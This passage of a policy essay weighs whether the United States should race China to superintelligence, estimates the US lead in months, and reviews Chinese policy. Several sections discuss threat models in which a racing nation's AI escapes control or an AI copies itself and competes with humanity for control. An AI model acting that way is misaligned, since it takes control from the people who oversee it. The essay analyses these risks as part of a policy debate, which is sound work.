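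In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs to set out the view they oppose. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect its dangers. That makes a mutual race worse, but it doesn't change the game, since a country still gets 4 by racing alone and only 3 if both hold back. Turning it into a stag hunt requires showing that racing is dangerous even for a country that races alone.

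Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, on the racers' own premises, each country should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and should race only if it expects the other to. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. A country that races alone then gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes. If it does finish, it has built a system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces, and that system could just as easily defeat the country's own forces if it escaped control.

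The argument works well against people who think superintelligence will be all-powerful, but less well against those who think AI will merely be very useful, because a merely useful technology gives rivals less reason to attack and is less dangerous if people lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman also expect a project to build superintelligence to look very different from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easy to verify. That now looks less plausible, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public.

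Both descriptions may be right under different conditions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that either pause, with no risk, or race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. They then varied the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. If losing control would do little harm compared with losing the race, both states race, especially when they are nearly level. If it would do enough harm, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, the result can be a stag hunt, or a case in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

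In this model, the game depends on how much each government believes it would lose. Two governments facing the same danger could play different games because one thinks the danger is a hoax. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived loss is rising, citing public letters and polls. But polls of citizens are weak evidence of what Trump or China's leaders believe, and Trump's public statements suggest otherwise.

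### When a safety rule pays

None of these models tells a legislator whether to pass a particular rule. For that, it helps to write down what the race argument asks people to compare. A rule pays when

(fall in catastrophe risk × loss from a catastrophe) > (rise in the chance that the rival leads × loss from the rival's lead)

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a rule requiring testing and incident reports lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance that China takes the lead by two points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and a Chinese lead as a loss of 20, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, so it is worth having.

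Suppose a one-year halt to training in the United States alone lowers the risk of catastrophe by two points, since Chinese developers carry on and much of the danger remains, and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 30 points. If a Chinese lead is one-fifth as bad as a catastrophe, the halt does more harm (6) than good (2). Someone with these fears about AI and China should therefore support the reporting rule and oppose the unilateral halt.

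The answers change with the scores. The halt would be worthwhile if a catastrophe were more than 15 times as bad as a Chinese lead, and many people who fear human extinction would put the ratio higher. The reporting rule would not be worthwhile if a catastrophe were less than twice as bad. Someone who thinks AI can't cause a catastrophe at all, as Andreessen does, should enter zero for the benefit and reject both measures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity (e) represents the same comparison. An e of 0.2 means that a disaster is five times as bad as a rival's success.

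The benefit of a rule is the reduction in catastrophe risk for the whole world, so it shrinks if the rule helps a rival that is more careless than the leader. A rule may also change what the rival does. The chance of a Chinese lead would rise by less than the delay alone suggests if American restraint made Chinese leaders less anxious to hurry, and by more if they saw it as an opportunity.

### Losing anyway, war and loss of control

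Advocates of racing tend to compare a world with rules to a world in which America wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) lists three other ways the race could end. The simplest is that the United States races and loses. At most one country can win, and a country that drops its safety rules to win may end up with neither the lead nor the rules. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now trying to be first to superintelligence, but think American racing could provoke it to try.

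Racing could also end in war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which tempts governments to hand decisions to machines, possibly even decisions about nuclear launches. Unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, so two rival governments may each believe they are stronger and expect to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could help a country find its rival's submarines and missile launchers. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack has a reason to use them early, even if the fear is mistaken.

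The most direct route to war is a preventive attack on data centres or chip factories by a country that expects to fall permanently behind. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing country to avoid that risk. Its rivals may not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing either. The country may keep its project secret, but a project that large is hard to hide. Or its rivals may think they can still win, in which case the race is close and the country could easily lose.

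Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would itself discourage countries from racing to build superintelligence.

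Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the research on whether ordinary arms races lead to war as mixed. Early studies linked rapid arming to war, but a 1987 study found that short bursts of arming did not raise the risk. A 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but races in nuclear weapons or between bitter rivals were not. Those exceptions are somewhat reassuring about the United States and China. However, neither kind of race involved a weapon that might cancel the other side's nuclear deterrent, as a lead in AI would have to do to be decisive.

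The third danger, loss of control, was absent from earlier arms races, because a battleship could not take control from the navy that built it. Whether AI could take control from its developers is a separate dispute, but racing plausibly makes it more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and these tests are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

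Advocates of speed reasonably answer that slowing development would slow safety work too, because researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by working with it, and the models can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but reply that controlling the AI would deal with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they consider. It would not stop a dictator from misusing an obedient system, for instance, or a frightened rival from starting a war. Preventing these catastrophes requires laws, treaties and public debate, which better models do little to speed up.

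The claim that racing has made developers less careful rests more on theory than on direct evidence. One example is that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligence in 2024, reportedly without having given it the promised 20% of the company's computing power. This fits the theory, but a company might have done the same to save money or beat an American competitor, regardless of China.

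### Would a careful leader be safer?

The best reply to these arguments is that someone will build superintelligence, so it should be the most careful developer. This builds on Aschenbrenner's point that a lead leaves room for caution. If China's developers are more reckless, an American rule that lets them win could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

The arithmetic partly supports this reply. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a Chinese winner would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, an unregulated American winner 10% and a regulated American winner 5%. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning without rules, the overall risk of catastrophe is 12%. If rules cut its chance of winning to 70%, the risk falls to 9.5%, so the rules are worth having even though they help the more dangerous competitor. If they cut it to 50%, the risk is 12.5%, higher than without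 rules, and Aschenbrenner is right.

The reply also depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals. If an unregulated American developer were as dangerous as a Chinese one, an American win would not lower the risk of catastrophe.

The model with full information makes Aschenbrenner's claim precise. The further ahead the leader is, the more precautions it can take, and it uses its whole lead on them, ending up level with the runner-up. That is close to Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. But the leader has to know its margin, and the laggard has to stay calm. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, described in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a frustrated laggard that is highly hostile and close to the leader's level will cut corners to gamble for advantage.

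A careful leader may not stay careful, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against a careless autocracy than against another democracy. Anyone making this reply therefore can't assume that American developers would be as careful in a desperate race as in a relaxed one.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China letting the United States finish without attacking, and then either accepting American terms or being disarmed at a tolerable cost. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They warn, too, that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that whoever controlled an AI strong enough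 to dominate foreign powers would have little to fear from courts or elections.

A leader can also use its advantage without speeding up. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share methods for controlling AI for the same reason. The finding that partial safety gains can encourage deployment is a reason for caution, but a weaker one between hostile rivals who would deploy anyway. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can last without an outside enforcer, but when the prize for winning is large, whether the two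 sides can reach it depends on how far ahead the leader is.

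## How large the US lead is and how leads shrink

Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead is useful only if someone knows the size of the lead. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about eight, both for the same Chinese model. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

### Turning test scores into months

Measuring a capability gap takes two steps. Researchers first put models on a common scale, often with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

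p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The researchers then find when the leading country first released a model as capable as the rival's newest one, and count the months between the two releases.

Anyone can do the second step by hand with the scores that Epoch AI (2026), a research group, publishes for its capability index. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which extends above the best American score at the time, so a gap calculated from one model can easily be wrong by several months.

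Expressed as a percentage, the gap looks small. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it scored only 4% below the best American model in Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7. But the scale has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every score would cut the percentage to about 2% without changing the models or the five-month lag. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap of that size can still correspond to a lag of several months.

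Percentages can also exaggerate the US lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 28% lower. Six days later, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Both figures can be right if American scores rose steeply in the autumn, because a short lag would then produce a large gap in scores.

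A lead of a given number of months represents a larger gap in capability when models are improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean closed models could do tasks more than twice as long.

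### Eight months or two?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) gives the longest of the main estimates of the US lead, about eight months. In April, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five fields and found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives almost the same figure, 2.2 months, based on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

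CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which is a good reply to the accusation that it picked them to flatter American companies. Two of the tests were also private, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the questions. Keeping tests private seems to matter a great deal, since *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

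The eight-month estimate still depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. V4 solved 32% of the cybersecurity tasks and 46% of the abstract puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and 79%. On three mathematics contests, V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5, though contest mathematics had become too easy to separate the best models. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one test each, so those two tests made up two-fifths of the result.

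CAISI's next estimate of the US lead was shorter, at six months. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers only cybersecurity, estimated that open models trail leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which a model must carry a plan through dozens of steps. The institute warned that open models had matched only the closed models of February and had not yet matched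 the large jump in ability that two American models made in April.

By October they apparently still hadn't caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch and the institute used different tests, so their results don't prove that the gap widened over the summer.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made one of the more careful estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. It brackets the gap between the American models just below and just above the Chinese one. These are the main figures for the year:

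| Published in 2026 | Model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests, two of them private | About 8 months |
| May, Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | Epoch's capability index | 4 months on average |
| Mid-year, yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| July, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own set | About 6 months |
| July, UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
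| July, scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's method, early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| December, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis scores | 93 days |

A reasonable estimate of the US lead in general ability in the middle of the year is four to eight months, with the upper half of that range more likely if private tests are reliable. The December figure is shorter, but it uses the index on which Chinese models have consistently looked closest. Amodei's "six to twelve months" is at or above the top of most of these estimates, so there may be less time for a slowdown than he assumes.

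### Open models are not the same as Chinese models

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people quote them as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps are similar at the moment because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further back than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

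The answers would differ if a Chinese company did not publish its best model. Alibaba already sells access to some large models without publishing them, but in Epoch's spring data the strongest of these, a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, scored slightly below Kimi K2.6.

American companies also hold back models, which estimates based on public releases don't count. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before its April launch, which was limited to selected partners because the model was so strong at hacking. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about another month to the true gap. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models as well, so these delays can't simply be added to the US lead.

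The US lead is four or five months if measured by when the United States had a model as good as Kimi K3. It is longer if measured by how long China will need to match the best American model. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach the level of Mythos Preview about nine months after its launch, while the trend for Chinese models as a whole implied eleven months. The second measure is the relevant one for judging how long the lead will last, but it is a forecast and depends on which trend continues. scaling01's trend lines show China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but they never cross on Epoch's index.

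### Kimi K3's two months near the top

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both in a test of building web pages. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months.

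Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish. Two-thirds of those tests covered images or agents, and none covered cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 found Kimi K3 less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but more than four months behind on Epoch's. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind, and probably six.

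CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 together, but only for hacking, and they did not estimate the US lead in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best American models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot was about to publish its weights for anyone to use.

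By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. In July, scaling01 had suspected that some of these models had already finished training and that their developers were holding them back, partly because they were unsure what the law would allow. If so, Axios' headline came from comparing Moonshot's newest model with competitors' older ones, since their newest had not been released.

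A shortage of chips helps explain why Moonshot couldn't respond as quickly. thezvi found access to Kimi K3 spotty, and its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, which usually meant producing much more text per answer than Fable 5 or Sol. Serving a model like that to many customers at once takes many chips, which then can't be used to train the next model. Moonshot says its new design gets 2.5 times as much ability from each unit of compute, but a more efficient design would help a company with more chips just as much. Moonshot's next leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind in December, so the company has remained competitive but hasn't regained third place.

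### How a follower catches up

Following is easier than leading because the leader has already found out what works. A developer that sees a competitor's model write reliable software knows the goal is achievable and can skip many failed experiments. Published research provides more detail. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report, the programs that make its chips run efficiently, and tools for running agents (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). American developers can use all of it, just as Chinese developers have learned from American papers and open-weight models.

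Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, narrows the lead further. Developers commonly distill their own models because it is an inexpensive way to make a small model behave like a large one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

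According to the agencies, American companies block customers in China, so the Chinese developers send requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams, and switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one. They particularly want a model's written reasoning, because a student model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs, such as accounts that never go idle. The agencies suggest that American companies should quietly give suspected copiers altered answers or a weaker model.

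The notice's dates can't be right as printed. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also say that distillation makes development "significantly" faster, but not by how many months.

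The claim about Kimi K3 is easier to check. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which came out 37 days before Kimi K3. The data came too late for pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It could have helped in post-training, when developers teach the model particular skills. thezvi thought, based on the model's behaviour, that Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. The Decoder adds that Kimi K3's weakness in mathematics and hacking could be another sign of distillation, though Moonshot may have just put less effort into those fields.

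In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. It also found that American firms help supply, through legal trade, the data used to train Chinese models. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese developers.

These accusations are in tension with the race argument, because a company that learns mainly by copying a stronger model has less to copy if that model improves more slowly. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Supporters of the argument who stress distillation to show that China cheats are also giving a reason to think China would have trouble leading alone.

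Researchers who move between countries take with them knowledge that isn't in any paper. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, is one of those who returned to China. But most researchers of Chinese origin in the United States stay, and Qian reports that they made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers there in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what their American competitors do and can offer fewer chips for experiments. On balance, the movement of researchers still helps the United States.

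Theft could close a gap faster than any of these methods. A spy who copied the file containing a model's weights would have the whole model at once, though the spy's country would still need chips to run it and skill to improve on it. Mahmood (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods against American AI companies, including espionage. A bigger lead makes the weights more worth stealing, so a country that races without guarding them may partly be helping its rival.

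Chinese developers also get American-designed chips by buying the types that Washington permits, smuggling the others, and renting computers in other countries. Renting is hard to police because the chips never enter China. Ahmed says tighter rules on rented chips are one reason Chinese companies may fall as much as nine months behind, and links constraints on compute to delays at Z.ai.

### What keeps a leader ahead

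The American advantage in compute is the hardest to copy. Export controls stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Qian thinks the supply of chips and memory is the main limit on Chinese AI.

Compute does not translate directly into ability, however. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 therefore used perhaps one-eleventh of the compute, yet it came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. Better methods, distillation or both made up for most of the difference in compute. This is the best evidence against the view that export controls alone can preserve a lead.

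The controls may have more effect after training, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a model and answer requests faster. Two countries with equally good models could have very different numbers of AI programmers or analysts at work. Low running costs offset some of this advantage. The British institute found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 at Anthropic's listed prices and $1.19 at DeepSeek's. However, DeepSeek's model got less far, and a listed price may not cover what a company spends.

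Chips also matter more as post-training grows. Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. In post-training, a model often learns by attempting huge numbers of tasks and having its attempts graded. A developer can't get the full benefit of this by downloading more text from the internet, which both Chinese and American companies can access.

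Recursive self-improvement could turn a temporary lead into a growing one, because a follower has to build its next model with weaker tools. scaling01's trend lines are compatible with this. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. But OpenAI was also gaining only 14, so the advantage may be Anthropic's rather than the whole country's. Followers also get some of the same help. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was among the best models at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips faster.

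### Can a country regain a lost lead?

The United States has held the overall lead since these measurements began, so there is no example of it regaining a lost lead. In the two closest cases, the leader recovered within months. The gap measured in *How far behind are open models?* was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew again. Kimi K3 seemed to have erased the lead in July but ranked ninth by September.

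China's record supports the same conclusion. Its companies have been behind throughout, with fewer chips and smaller staffs, yet they have repeatedly matched what American companies had achieved a few months earlier. This fits Abiri's claim that a burst of speed does not produce a lasting lead. Being a few months behind has also not, so far, stopped any company from competing. An American developer that fell behind would start with more compute than its Chinese competitors had when they were catching up. It could also study their open-weight models for as long as they kept publishing them, though a Chinese company with the world's best model might well stop doing so.

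The premise that a lost lead is lost forever therefore rests on recursive self-improvement, which the record since 2024 can't rule out. But if it were already happening on a large scale, the gap in months should be getting steadily longer, and the evidence for that is mixed. Epoch's average gap grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while the British institute's cybersecurity gap and CAISI's general one both shrank. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the American lead "narrow and fragile", and these figures support "narrow" better than "fragile".

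## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

A narrow American lead is more worrying if China is trying to overtake. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America should slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. People who make this argument may mean that China wants to lead the world in AI, that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first, or that its companies are. These claims are separate, because a government can want AI in every factory without believing in superintelligence, and a company can pursue superintelligence without government orders, as American companies do.

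Plans, targets and subsidies are good evidence that a government wants to lead in AI, but little evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, because governments use the same tools to promote electric cars.

A state project to build superintelligence would leave other evidence. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips working together. China is short of them, so its government would probably have to take chips from competing companies and pool them. It would also want every foreign chip it could get and would have good reason to stop researchers from publishing. The best evidence of a company's aims is how it uses its own scarce chips. Executives' speeches are weaker evidence because they also serve to attract investors and recruits.

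### Plans and money

China clearly wants to lead in AI. In the 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted the core AI industry to be worth 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, by 2030. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the "core smart economy industries" were already worth at least that much, though the two figures may not cover the same businesses.

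Later policy has mostly been about using AI. The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the policy and described its most urgent aims as reviving the economy and coping with demographic problems.

China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the phrase may mean only a system that is useful in many fields. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had already called for attention to general AI and its risks. The state also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but its director,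 Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

None of this amounts to a crash programme. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for existing capabilities.

The Chinese government publishes no total for its spending on AI. It set up a 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) fund for the chip industry in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI fund in January 2025. Bank of America estimated that total Chinese investment in AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion in 2025, with up to $56 billion of it from the government. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments at over $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. These figures are rough and cover different things,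 but they are hard to reconcile with the warning to Congress by Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

The Chinese state pays for a much larger share of its country's investment than the American government does, but the same money supports chips for phones and cars, and data centres for ordinary businesses. Beijing's treatment of chips helps show whether any of it is for superintelligence. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power. It has even made American chips harder to get. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing required companies to seek approval before buying, and Graylin reported in spring 2026 that Nvidia had apparently sold none.

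A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably not refuse those chips. Refusing them makes sense if the aim is a strong Chinese chip industry in ten years. The refusal is the best public evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence, and it is stronger evidence than any speech because the policy hurts Chinese companies.

### Official hopes and fears

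In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was a "new engine of world economic growth", and grouped it with steam power, electricity and the internet. He wanted AI to be "always under human control" and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. He also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* interprets as a criticism of American chip controls.

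Chinese leaders tailor what they say to foreign guests, and other official language has been more combative. Mint reports that in September 2026 a top Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. In *China's AI Strategy*, the editor who introduces Di thinks the leadership favours practical uses of AI, but also describes Xi as having a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems. A leader who believes that may spend heavily on AI without caring much about who reaches superintelligence first.

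Chinese officials have also written about loss of control. China's internet regulator warned in the 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition also covers agents and self-improving AI, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, which relays a *Guardian* report. In November, writers in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest such language yet in such an authoritative outlet.

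The *Qiushi* article could support either reading of Chinese intentions. Officials who start to believe in an intelligence explosion have a reason to prevent one, but also a reason to want the first one to be Chinese. The article did not call for a slowdown, and neither did Xi when he met Trump in September. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, expects Beijing to tell a worried America to restrain its own AI. He thinks the United States is running a sprint and China a marathon. If he is right, the claim that China won't slow down is true, even though China isn't racing to superintelligence.

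### What the companies want

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot with the same goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". AI Snack Bytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI* quotes him as saying that AGI "is not the endpoint" and that AI will go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud computing business, and the company's shares jumped after the speech.

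More recently, Chinese AI companies have talked about building AI that improves itself. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. He thinks Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That would help explain why the engineers quoted by Mint see an AI apocalypse as a distant, first-world problem. But they also say they trail American companies and may simply have seen fewer alarming results.

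Chinese AI companies have much less money and fewer employees than their American rivals. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, according to Qian. But a company can still race on a small budget, and efficient methods have kept Moonshot and DeepSeek within months of the frontier. It is reasonable to conclude that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and that at least one has announced superintelligence as a goal, though none can yet spend as much as their American rivals.

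It is less clear how far the state shares their ambitions. Graylin says Chinese AI companies put far more effort into beating one another than into any common plan. He adds that before January 2025 the Chinese government had little idea what DeepSeek had achieved. But he says the state can direct these companies when it sees a vital interest, and that it has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

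### China's rules for AI

Chinese AI developers have worked under binding rules for years, though Americans who use the race argument sometimes assume they have none. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that observers often call the country's approach "vertical" and the European Union's "horizontal". Chinese regulators have written separate rules for particular uses of AI, while the EU has one broad law.

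- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022):** Companies must register algorithms that could influence public opinion and let users turn off personalised recommendations.
- **Deepfakes (January 2023):** Providers of tools that generate or alter faces, voices and video must check users' identities and mark content that could mislead people.
- **Generative AI (August 2023):** Services open to the Chinese public must follow rules on content, training data and personal information. Those able to sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.
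- **Labelling (September 2025):** Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video where it might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users.

China has since restricted AI companions for minors as well, Ámbito's *El plan de China con la IA* reports.

For the security assessment, the technical standard for generative AI requires a company to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and its model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Much of the assessment is political. A model that criticises the Communist Party is a serious problem for the company, while one that is good at finding software flaws may pass.

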